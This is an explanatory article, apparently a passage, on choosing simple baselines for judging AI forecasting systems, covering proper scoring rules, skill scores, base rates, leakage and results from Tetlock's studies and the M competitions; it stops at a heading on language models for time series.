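# Which Simple Baselines AI Forecasting Systems Should Have to Beat

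## Scores, baselines and skill

An AI forecasting system is a program that predicts things nobody can yet observe, such as next month's electricity demand or the winner of an election. Statisticians have built such programs for decades. Many newer ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can search the news, reason about what it finds and give a numerical forecast. Developers often report that these forecasts are accurate, and sometimes that they are as accurate as those of skilled people.

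Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because some things are easy to predict. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right. Testers therefore compare a system's score with that of a baseline, which is a simple, fully specified forecasting rule. In its guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization uses "skill" to mean accuracy relative to such a reference, because forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather is easier to forecast. The tester's choice of baseline can make the same system's result look impressive or negligible.

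### Two kinds of forecast

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of target, one of which is a numerical series. The forecaster sees past values, such as monthly sales up to December, and predicts the next several, either as one best guess per month or as a spread of values with probabilities. Testers usually score best guesses by the size of the error, often after dividing it by the error of a rule that repeats an earlier value.

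The other target is an event. The forecaster is given a yes/no question, such as "Will this person be president on 1 June?", with a date and a rule for settling it. The forecast is the probability that the question will resolve "yes", meaning that the rule will give that answer on that date. Numerical forecasts are usually compared with statistical models, but event forecasts are compared with forecasts from people and with prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

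Series and event questions overlap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes how a tester can turn any series into an event by asking whether its value on a later date will exceed its value today. These questions look alike but differ a good deal in difficulty. For a share price over one week, 50% is a sensible answer, but for a running total that can only rise, a good answer is close to 100%.

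### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now the best-known score for event forecasts while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave scores twice as large as the modern version.

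Brier was worried about forecasters who played the scoring system. If a score gives better marks for some number other than the forecaster's real estimate, a clever forecaster will report that other number. Statisticians call a score proper when this cannot pay, that is, when forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. A little algebra shows that the Brier score has this property. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but writes down p. The expected score is

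(1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecast that is too extreme or too cautious worsens the score on average.

Absolute error can reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an absolute error of 0.42 when reporting 70%, but only 0.30 when reporting 100%. The Brier score favors the honest forecast, which has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%.

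The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower log scores are also better, and always saying 50% scores 0.69. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen scores 4.6, one who gives 99.9% scores 6.9, and one who gives 100% scores infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. The Brier score barely separates these cases (0.980, 0.998 and 1). This is a reason to prefer the log score when rare disasters matter, and the Brier score when one careless forecast of 0% or 100% shouldn't determine the result of a whole test.

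Neither number means much to a newcomer. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore proposed the Brier Index for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large public test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the Brier Index, higher is better, 100 is perfect foresight, and always saying 50% scores 50. A score of 70 is what a forecaster would get by saying 70% for everything that happens and 30% for everything that doesn't. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who said 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of every question but score only 51.

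The index is not strictly proper. Its creators originally claimed that it was, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, taking the square root of the squared error leaves absolute error, which creates the bad incentive described above. This distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to honest forecasting. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores and converts only the average to the index, so its ranking is the same under either measure.

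### Three baselines and 100 questions

A tester can forecast a yes/no question in several ways without knowing anything specific about it. The no-information forecast gives every outcome equal probability, so 50% each to yes and no. The naive forecast is that nothing will change, so it gives 0% to "Will the government fall this year?" and 100% to "Will the government survive the year?" The base-rate forecast is how often similar past questions resolved "yes". If one government in five fell in a typical past year, the base-rate forecast that the government will fall this year is 20%.

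A base rate has to match the length of time a question covers. If an event has the same probability f each year, independent of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A yearly rate of 10% becomes about 41% over five years and under 3% over one quarter. Applying the yearly rate to a three-month question makes the baseline needlessly weak.

The skill score turns the comparison with a baseline into a single number:

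Skill score = 1 − (system's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the system removes. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a tie with the baseline, and negative for a system that does worse.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some change will happen, and 20 resolve "yes". Always forecasting 0% scores 0 on the 80 questions that resolve "no" and 1 on the other 20, for an average Brier score of 0.20. Always forecasting 20% scores 0.04 on each of the 80 and 0.64 on each of the 20, for an average of 0.16. A forecasting system that averages 0.15 on the same questions has a Brier Index of 61.3.

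| Same answer to every question | Brier score | Log score | Brier Index | Skill of a system scoring 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no-information) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 50.0 | 40% |
| 0% (naive) | 0.20 | infinite | 55.3 | 25% |
| 20% (base rate) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 60.0 | 6% |

The developer of this system could truthfully report that it removes 40% of the error of an uninformed guess, but it removes only about 6% of the error of a rule that anyone with a record of similar questions could apply in a few seconds. With 100 questions, that 6% margin may be luck.

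The ranking of the three baselines depends on how often the answer is "yes". If a share r of the questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who always says p scores (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The derivation is the same as for the honest forecaster, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. When half the questions resolve "yes", the base-rate and no-information forecasts both score 0.25, and always saying 0% scores a worse 0.50. When only 5% do, the no-information forecast still scores 0.25, but always saying 0% scores 0.05 and the base rate scores 0.0475. A system that scored 0.05 on these questions would have a skill of 80% against the no-information forecast, even though it only matched a rule that always says "no" and did slightly worse than the base rate. Comparing a system with a 50% forecast is therefore most misleading on tests full of rare events.

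*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* proves that no score that averages a separate mark for each question can both make honesty optimal, as a proper score does, and give all ignorant forecasts the same expected mark. The choice of baseline therefore matters. Suppose a forecast of p earns S₁(p) when the event happens and S₀(p) when it does not. For honesty to be optimal, the ratio of the slopes of S₀ and S₁ must equal −p/(1 − p), which changes with p. For every constant forecast to earn the same expected mark, that ratio must be the same at every p, so no score can meet both conditions. Jolliffe and Stephenson would keep proper scores and give up a unique absolute benchmark. They suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast, which in the table means 0.16, not 0.25.

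### Where the base rate comes from

The 20% in the example is the frequency among the test questions themselves, which nobody could have known until they resolved. Brier noticed the same problem. In his illustration it rained on three of ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%. But he pointed out that a real forecaster would have to rely on climatological records, and he calculated the score for a record that suggested 20%. On the modern scale, the score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22.

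The effect is often larger. If past questions had suggested 40% in the 100-question example, the base-rate forecast would have scored 0.20, no better than always saying 0%, and the system's skill against it would be 25% instead of 6%. A base rate taken from the test sample is harder to beat than any constant forecast a person could have made at the time. Jolliffe and Stephenson also point out that the skill score stays proper only if the base rate comes from data other than the test data. Otherwise the outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and honest forecasting is optimal only in the limit of a very large sample. The remedy is to compute the base rate from earlier questions and publish it before the test questions resolve.

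Fixing the base rate early still leaves open which past questions count as similar. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about coups, of which 2 resolve "yes", and 50 are about cabinet resignations, of which 18 do. A single base rate for the whole set scores 0.16, so the system with 0.15 beats it. But separate base rates of 4% and 36% score about 0.134 together, and the system loses to them. Most of its apparent skill was the ability to tell coup questions from resignation questions. The WMO guide warns that pooling unlike places or seasons can make weather forecasts look more skilful than they are, and Hamill and Juras (2006) list the Brier skill score among the measures at risk. The danger seems greater for AI systems, because a question set that covers both share prices and wars is more varied than weather records.

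### What weather forecasters learned

Meteorologists have two standard baselines. Climatology is a base rate, the long-run average or frequency for the place and season. Persistence, or the naive forecast, is the prediction that conditions will stay as they are. Neither is always stronger. Persistence does well for tomorrow's temperature but badly three weeks ahead, when today's weather has lost its influence.

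For a series that fluctuates around a stable average, the relative accuracy of climatology and persistence depends on the correlation c between the current value and the value to be forecast. In units of the series' variance, climatology has a mean squared error of 1 and persistence has one of 2(1 − c), so persistence is more accurate when c is above 0.5. A weighted mixture of the two, which pulls the current value toward the average, has an error of 1 − c² and beats both. At c = 0.5, climatology and persistence both have an error of 1, and the mixture has an error of 0.75. A system with an error of 0.70 then has 30% skill against either standard baseline and about 7% against the mixture.

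The meteorologist Allan Murphy noted in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) that specialists had known about the combination of climatology and persistence for more than thirty years, but it had made almost no difference to how they checked their forecasts. They generally agreed that the most accurate naive method should be the reference, and Murphy expected skill scores for many types of operational forecast to fall if they acted on that agreement. Convenience is enough to explain why weak baselines survive, without assuming bad faith, and there is little reason to expect AI developers to be immune to it.

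### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known attempt to hold human judgment to baselines of this kind is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's almost twenty-year project, published in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. It collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Participants typically rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The no-information forecast is then one third for each outcome, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. He also compared the experts with simple extrapolation rules, which predict more of the same, and with formal statistical models.

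Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarized the results in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple extrapolation. The statistical models beat everyone. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, whom Tetlock called foxes, beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules. Hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, lost to both.

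Popular accounts shortened this to "experts are no better than chimpanzees". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since objected, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022–2023), that the study did not show this. It showed that specialists struggled to beat colleagues from other fields, and had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates, a stronger baseline than random guessing, on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators.

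The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), complained that Tetlock's questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzees, meaning random guessers. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions he considered dumb, and the experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin if he had included obvious ones. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the answer options also helped the chimpanzee, because none was as implausible as economic growth of a million per cent. Spreading probability equally over three plausible outcomes cannot go far wrong. Caplan's objection is correct about the chimpanzee, but it is a much weaker defence of the experts against the extrapolation rules, which would also have got the obvious questions right. Collins draws the same conclusion and treats extrapolation as the proper benchmark.

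Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues write that Tetlock's earlier study was not designed to bring out the best in its participants, who were anonymous and had nothing to win. Tetlock's team later won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. The team reported beating the simple average of its own control group, volunteers who worked alone and without training, by 60%. That baseline is harder to beat than random guessing but much easier to beat than the team's own "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants. With a different baseline, the same team could have reported a much larger or smaller margin.

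### Backtests, live tests and leakage

In a live test, the system submits its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so testers may have to wait years for results, as Tetlock did. A backtest is faster because it uses questions whose answers the testers already know, and it limits the system to information from before each forecast date. Unlike a live test, a backtest can suffer from leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system through its search tools or its training data.

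Besides being fast, backtests let every system and baseline answer identical questions. Kevin Murphy found in a backtest on ForecastBench questions that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, so scores from different sets of questions are hardly comparable. Murphy chose questions dated after the models' training data ended and filtered later material out of the search results. An audit with a second model still flagged 1.5% of the remaining results. He does not regard the backtest as proof of how his system would perform live.

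A small amount of leakage can matter because it improves the system's score but not that of a baseline such as always forecasting 50%. If a system in the 100-question example forecast the 20% base rate on every question except six typical ones whose outcomes had leaked to it, it would score 0 on those six and average 0.16 on the other 94, for an overall score of 0.15. Its 6% skill against the base rate would come entirely from leakage.

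## The M competitions and their simple benchmarks

The M competitions provide the longest record of elaborate systems losing to simple rules at forecasting numerical series. The researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run six of these public contests since 1982. In most of them, the organizers publish the history of many series, withhold the latest values and ask contestants to forecast them. The organizers also run a set of simple methods on the same series as baselines, which their papers call benchmarks.

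### The simple methods

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last seasonal cycle. Suppose a shop's quarterly sales over two years are 10, 20, 30, 40, 12, 22, 32 and 42, and its sales in the third year are 14, 24, 34 and 44. The naive forecast is 42 for every quarter, so it misses by 28, 18, 8 and 2, an average of 14. The seasonal naive forecast is 12, 22, 32 and 42, so it misses by 2 each time.

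The M competitions also use a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, called Naive 2. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes the method. It first tests whether values one seasonal cycle apart are correlated. If they are, it estimates a factor for each season, such as 0.45 for a first quarter that runs at 45% of the average. It divides the series by these factors, repeats the last adjusted value and multiplies the factors back in. If the test finds no seasonality, or the data are yearly, Naive 2 is the same as the naive forecast. The shop's eight figures are too few to pass the test, but with the adjustment applied anyway the forecasts are about 12.4, 22.2, 32.1 and 42.0, with an average error of 1.8. Naive 2 does slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast here because it bases the level for the whole year on the latest quarter,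 which includes some of the growth.

Simple exponential smoothing averages the whole history but gives recent values more weight:

New forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

With α = 0.5, the latest value has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. At α = 1 the method becomes the naive forecast, and when α is close to 0 it barely reacts to new data. The method is therefore a compromise between the last value and the long-run average, similar to the mixture of persistence and climatology that beat either one alone in weather forecasting.

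Simple exponential smoothing predicts a flat line. Holt's method adds a smoothed estimate of the slope and extends that slope indefinitely, so its forecasts tend to overshoot at long horizons. Damped exponential smoothing shrinks the slope a little at each step, so the forecast levels off. Comb, the main baseline of the fourth competition, is the plain average of these three forecasts, made after seasonal adjustment. If a series stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 a period, simple smoothing predicts 100, 100 and 100 for the next three periods, and Holt's method predicts 110, 120 and 130. Damped smoothing that keeps 80% of the slope at each step predicts 108, 114.4 and 119.5. Comb predicts about 106, 111.5 and 116.5.

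### Three rounds to the simple methods

The competitions grew out of a result that was unpopular with academic statisticians. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared established forecasting methods on real series. The most respected was the Box–Jenkins approach, in which a statistician studies a series and chooses a suitable model from a family called ARIMA. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that, on average, Naive 2 was 1.4% more accurate than Box–Jenkins and simple exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate.

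The first M competition, in 1982, was open to other forecasters. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that six contestants forecast up to 1,001 series and that a simple exponential smoothing method again beat Box–Jenkins. Averaging the forecasts of several methods also improved accuracy, at a time when many specialists believed that the forecaster's job was to find the one correct model for each series.

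The second competition addressed the possible objection that real forecasters know things a bare series leaves out. It ran in real time from 1987 to 1989 and let five participants adjust their forecasts for 29 series using inside information from companies and their knowledge of the economy. Their judgment did not improve on the statistical forecasts. The sample was small, and the organizers had disguised the companies' figures with multipliers, which may have made judgment harder to apply.

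The third competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series and fifteen participants, some of whom used neural networks. A new method called Theta won. Castle and colleagues describe its standard version as simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line fitted through the series. Theta's average percentage error was 2.46 points below that of Naive 2, 1.31 below simple exponential smoothing and 1 point below Box–Jenkins. By then forecasters had twenty years of evidence that complexity alone did not make forecasts more accurate. Makridakis and Petropoulos call the period a "forecasting winter".

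### Putting errors on one scale

Sales of a car maker run to millions and those of a village shop to dozens, so an average of raw errors would be an average over the car makers. The third and fourth competitions used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For h forecasts it is

sMAPE = (100/h) × Σ |actual − forecast| ÷ ((|actual| + |forecast|)/2)

The seasonal naive forecast for the shop has an sMAPE of 8.7%. Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. Forecasting 3 too many in every quarter gives 11.5%, while forecasting 3 too few gives 13.4%, because a higher forecast also increases the denominator. Castle and colleagues show this algebraically and note that sMAPE also changes when a constant is added to the data. A forecast of 12°C on a day that reaches 10°C has an sMAPE of 18%, but the same forecast in kelvins has an sMAPE of 0.7%.

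Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different scale, the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides a method's average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the training data, meaning the history that the contestants receive:

MASE = (1/h) × Σ |actual − forecast| ÷ (1/(n − m)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)|

The numerator sums over the h test periods, and the denominator sums over the training observations from t = m + 1 to n. The season length m is 4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly data, and 1 when the naive forecast repeats the last value.

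The choice of m can decide whether a model looks good. In the second year, the shop's sales in each quarter differed by 2 from the same quarter of the first year, so the seasonal denominator is 2. From one quarter to the next over the two years, sales changed by 10, 10, 10, 28, 10, 10 and 10, so the plain denominator is 88 ÷ 7 = 12.57. A model that misses the third year by 3 on average has a MASE of 1.5 with the seasonal denominator and 0.24 with the plain one. Its developer could report that it made less than a quarter of the naive forecast's error, even though copying last year's figures would have been more accurate.

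Reporting the baseline's MASE next to the model's prevents this. The seasonal naive forecast scores 1.0 with the seasonal denominator and 0.16 with the plain one, and the model's error is 1.5 times the baseline's either way.

The fourth competition built such a comparison into its final score, the overall weighted average, or OWA:

OWA = ½ × (method's sMAPE ÷ Naive 2's sMAPE + method's MASE ÷ Naive 2's MASE)

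The organizers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all series before dividing by Naive 2's averages, so Naive 2 has an OWA of exactly 1. A lower OWA is better. The skill score against Naive 2 is 1 minus the OWA.

### M4: 100,000 series

The fourth competition, M4, ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods on the competition's 100,000 series. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that the organizers drew these at random from a database of 900,000 series, mostly economic, financial, demographic and industrial. Contestants forecast six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones. These made up 95% of the series, so the 414 hourly series, for instance, hardly affected the result. The organizers removed the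 names and dates so that contestants could not use outside knowledge.

Machine learning had improved a great deal since 2000, and six M4 entries relied on it alone. M4's organizer, the University of Nicosia, reports that none of the six beat Comb and only one beat Naive 2, which adjusts for the season and repeats the last value. Many of the series were short, some with only 13 yearly observations, which gives a flexible model little to learn from.

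Seventeen methods did beat Comb, and 12 of those were themselves combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner was a new hybrid by Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, who joined exponential smoothing to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and trained it on many series at once. Agathangelou and colleagues report that it beat Comb by 9.4% on sMAPE and 8.6% on OWA. The runner-up used machine learning only to weight several conventional forecasts, and beat Comb by 6.7% on OWA. The tenth-placed method beat it by 3.2%.

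| M4 method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 13.56 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Comb | 12.56 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 11.37 | 1.54 | 0.82 |

Smyl's method has a skill of 18% over Naive 2 on OWA, about twice its margin over Comb. Makridakis and Petropoulos report a 19.3% advantage over Naive 2 on sMAPE, but they divide the gap by the error of Smyl's method. Dividing by Naive 2's error, as a skill score does, gives 16%.

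Smyl's margin is smaller against a harder baseline than Comb. The sixth-placed entry, by Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov, was the median of four standard statistical methods and beat Comb by 5.6% on OWA. Smyl's hybrid had an error only about 3% lower than theirs, though a gap that size is unlikely to be luck across 100,000 series. If their median had been the official baseline, M4 would probably have a more modest reputation as a breakthrough for machine learning.

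The extra accuracy also took a lot of computing. The software company SAS reported on its forecasting blog that the plain naive method took 12 seconds to forecast all 100,000 series, while the two best methods took 6 days and 32 days. Such run times hardly matter when forecasting an annual budget, but they could rule a method out for a retailer that makes millions of forecasts each week.

### How far to trust MASE

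M4's winner, the best of 61 methods, had a MASE of 1.536, which *M4 forecasting competition* reproduces from the public files. MASE divides a method's error by the naive forecast's error one step (or one season) ahead, but the contestants had to forecast up to 48 steps ahead, and errors grow with distance. The score therefore doesn't mean that the winner's errors were about 50% larger than the naive forecast's over the same horizon.

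For a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, the typical error of a naive forecast h steps ahead is √h times its error one step ahead. Averaged over M4's six yearly steps, this gives the naive forecast a MASE of about 1.8, even though it is the best possible forecast for such a series. A method that scored 1.5 on real yearly data might therefore be very good. A MASE below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for skill, so a method's MASE should be compared with the baseline's over the same horizon.

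Growth distorts the denominator too. If a series rises by exactly 10% a year, the naive forecast for the next year has a MASE of 1.6 after ten years and 4.1 after forty, because the denominator still includes the small changes of the early decades. Castle and colleagues show that for series with steady percentage growth, MASE rises roughly in proportion to the length of the history. Identical forecasts can therefore get different scores if one test uses a longer history.

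The usual reason for dividing by the naive forecast's error in the training data, rather than in the test period, is that the training data cover more time and give a steadier denominator. The test period is short, and if the value happened not to change during it, the naive error would be zero and the ratio infinite.

Even so, MASE is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens if a series never changed during training or repeated the same seasonal pattern exactly. Castle and colleagues set MASE to zero in such cases, which is the score of a perfect forecast, whatever the method predicted. Makridakis and colleagues defend scaled errors in their M5 paper by arguing that they fail only in this extreme case, while a percentage error fails whenever a single actual value is zero, which is common in shop sales. Almost constant series do more harm in practice. If 99 series have a MASE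 of 1 and one nearly flat series has a MASE of 200, the average is 2.99, and the nearly flat series accounts for two-thirds of it.

Averaging ratios can also give contradictory results when the ratios compare two methods directly. Suppose method A makes half the error of method B on one series and twice its error on another. The average ratio of A to B is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so A looks 25% worse. But the average ratio of B to A is also 1.25, so B looks 25% worse too. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) point to the geometric mean of the ratios as an alternative, which here is 1 in both directions, a tie. However, one series with a perfect forecast makes the whole geometric mean zero. MASE uses the same denominator for every method on a given series, so it can never rank A above B and B above A. It is in effect a weighted average of ordinary errors, with the most weight on series that were steady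 in the past. It is a reasonable way to rank methods, but a poor basis for saying that one is "25% better than naive".

### M5: Walmart's sales

In M5, held in 2020, contestants forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores for the next 28 days. Together with totals by store, state, department and category, these sales made up 42,840 series. Unlike in M4, contestants also received data on prices, holidays and promotions. The organizers ran M5 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and 5,507 teams took part.

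Most products sell nothing on most days, and this made MASE unsuitable. If a product sells 0 on 60% of days and 5 on the rest, it sells 2 a day on average. A forecast of 0 has an average absolute error of 2.0, and a forecast of 2 has a worse one of 2.4, so absolute error rewards a shop for never restocking. Squared error favors the forecast of 2, by 6 to 10. M5 therefore used the root mean squared scaled error:

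RMSSE = √(mean squared error over the 28 test days ÷ mean squared one-day change in the training data)

The final score, WRMSSE, is an average across all series, weighted by each series' recent dollar sales. Each series' error is divided by that of the plain naive forecast, which ignores the strong weekly pattern in shop sales, so a score below 1 was easy to get. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats sales from the same weekday of the last observed week, scored 0.847.

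M5 had 24 baselines. The most accurate, ES_bu, automatically chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate with little experience of sales forecasting, won with a score of 0.520 by averaging models built with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| M5 baseline | Its WRMSSE | Teams that beat it | Winner's skill against it |
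|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.752 | 48.4% | 70% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 35.8% | 39% |
| ES_bu | 0.671 | 7.5% | 22% |

More than half of the teams forecast less accurately than the rule that tomorrow's sales will equal today's, and over 92% did worse than ES_bu, a method that many retailers already had in their software. But Im's entry and the next four were more than 20% better than ES_bu, and all of the top 50 were at least 14% better. This was the first M competition in which pure machine learning clearly beat every statistical baseline.

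The data explain the reversal at least as much as two years of progress in machine learning do. Walmart's series were long, covered the same dates and moved together, so a model trained on all of them could apply what it learned from one product to another. The top entries also used prices and promotions, which ES_bu ignored. The organizers' own four machine-learning baselines, two neural networks and two sets of decision trees, were built with less care and again did badly, scoring between 0.961 and 1.065, all worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

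The level of detail affects the result as much as the choice of baseline does. Im's error was 53% lower than that of ES_bu for Walmart's total sales, but only 3% lower (0.884 against 0.915) for a single product in a single store, which is the forecast a manager needs to stock a shelf. Sales of one product on one day are mostly chance, so there was little pattern for any method to predict.

Weighting series by dollar sales also helped determine the winners. When Makridakis and colleagues averaged the top 50 entries' ranks across all series, counting each series equally, Im fell to 13th place. The runner-up fell to 47th, behind ES_bu, although its official score was 21% better than that baseline's. Hyndman and Koehler had left average ranks out of their own comparison because ranks don't measure the size of errors. The official score is more sensible for a company that wants to protect its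 revenue, but the 21% lead over the baseline held only for the high-revenue series.

### M6: a baseline with no information

The sixth competition moved to financial markets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live contest with 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like shares). Every four weeks, for twelve rounds starting in March 2022, teams submitted a portfolio and forecast the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the 100, ranked from lowest to highest.

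The forecasts earned a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories. It compares running totals of the probabilities:

RPS = (1/5) × Σ (forecast probability of fifth j or lower − outcome)², for j = 1 to 5

The outcome is 1 if the asset landed in fifth j or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and near misses score lower than large ones. If an asset finishes in the top fifth, a team that was certain it would finish one fifth lower scores 0.2, and a team that was certain of the bottom fifth scores 0.8.

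The no-information baseline gave each asset a 20% chance of ending in each fifth. It scores 0.24 on assets that end in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 on those in the second or fourth and 0.08 on those in the middle, for an average of 0.16 (lower is better). Of the 163 teams that competed for the full year, 38 (23.3%) beat it. The median team scored 0.162 and the average team 0.179. Portfolios were scored by return divided by its standard deviation, and the baseline put equal money into all 100 assets. This baseline was beaten by 47 teams (28.8%). Only 11 teams (6.7%) beat both baselines, and none of them improved on the equal-probability forecast by more than 2.2%.

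This baseline beat three-quarters of the field because teams had little information with which to improve on it. By design, exactly a fifth of the assets land in each fifth, so equal probabilities are already the correct base rate for the whole set. Market prices also reflect most of the public information about which asset will do best. Teams that departed from equal probabilities therefore mainly risked being overconfident. A team that picked a fifth at random for each asset and gave it 100% would average 0.32, twice the baseline's score. Even among the 38 successful teams, outcomes given probabilities above about 30% happened less often than the teams had predicted.

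Twenty-five teams submitted the baseline's own forecasts and so could not beat it. Excluding them raises the share of teams that beat the baseline from 23.3% to about 28%. Many teams also lost interest, and the organizers reused a team's last submission if it sent nothing new. By the final round only 28% of the forecasts were new, so some of the losses to the baseline reflect neglect. All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated their forecasts in every round.

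Three teams beat the baseline in all twelve months. A team with an even chance each month would do this about once in 4,000 tries, so these three probably had some skill. They could have done it without spotting winners, because a steady bond fund will usually finish nearer the middle than a volatile technology stock. A baseline that used how often each asset had finished in each of the five groups would have captured this, and would probably have been harder to beat than 0.16.

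### Practices that carry over to AI claims

The M competitions tested statistical programs and, later, machine learning methods. Tests of language models on numerical series and events have the same problems, and four of the organizers' practices would suit these tests too.

The organizers named their baselines beforehand. A developer who picks a baseline after seeing the results can choose one that makes the system look good, as M5's three rows show. Makridakis and colleagues did single out ES_bu from 24 candidates because it turned out to be the best, but choosing it afterward made the test harder for contestants. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports that they also wrote down ten predictions about M5's findings five days before it began and later checked them.

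The M competitions withheld the test data from competitors. M5's teams could submit many attempts but had to choose one for the final ranking without seeing its score. If each team could have chosen its best attempt afterwards, 12.2% would have beaten ES_bu instead of 7.5%. Developers who try many prompts and report the best one are choosing after seeing the scores, which M5 did not allow. Test data also stop being secret once a contest ends. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page says M4's test values were released on 4 July 2018, so they may be in the training data of any language model trained since then. M6 avoided this problem because it was a live test.

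The M4 organizers reran almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine, and published the code on GitHub. The computing times come from those reruns. M5's prize winners had to supply code or a working program, and the organizers checked that it reproduced the submitted forecasts to within 2%. Few other entrants volunteered details, so the organizers could obtain descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods. Reproducing forecasts is harder for a language model behind a company's interface, since the company may change or withdraw the model, but the prompts, the forecasts and the code for the baselines can all be public.

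The M competitions also used many series, but that offers less protection than one might expect. Castle and colleagues compared 645 yearly series from M3 with 23,000 from M4 and found that accuracy varied from one forecast date to the next by about as much in both sets. The ranking of methods could also change with the date. Series that share a recession or a boom are not independent, so a thousand questions about one month may carry little more information than a few dozen. In M6, each team made 1,200 forecasts across 100 assets, but these covered only twelve months of market history.

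A large sample can also be unrepresentative. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) notes that M4 excluded series with gaps or frequent zeros and included few daily or weekly series, though businesses have many series of both kinds. Before drawing lessons from six earlier Kaggle contests, Bojer and Meldgaard ran the naive and seasonal naive forecasts on all of them, because the contests' rankings compared contestants only with one another. They chose these two methods, which any developer could run in a spreadsheet, because they still work when data are missing.

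## Language models on numerical time series

After M5, several groups reused language models to forecast numerical series. A language model learns from text to predict the next word from the words before it, and the groups hoped that what it had learned about order in sentences would carry over to order in numbers. The obvious baseline for such a system is the same system with the language model removed.

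### Taking the language model out

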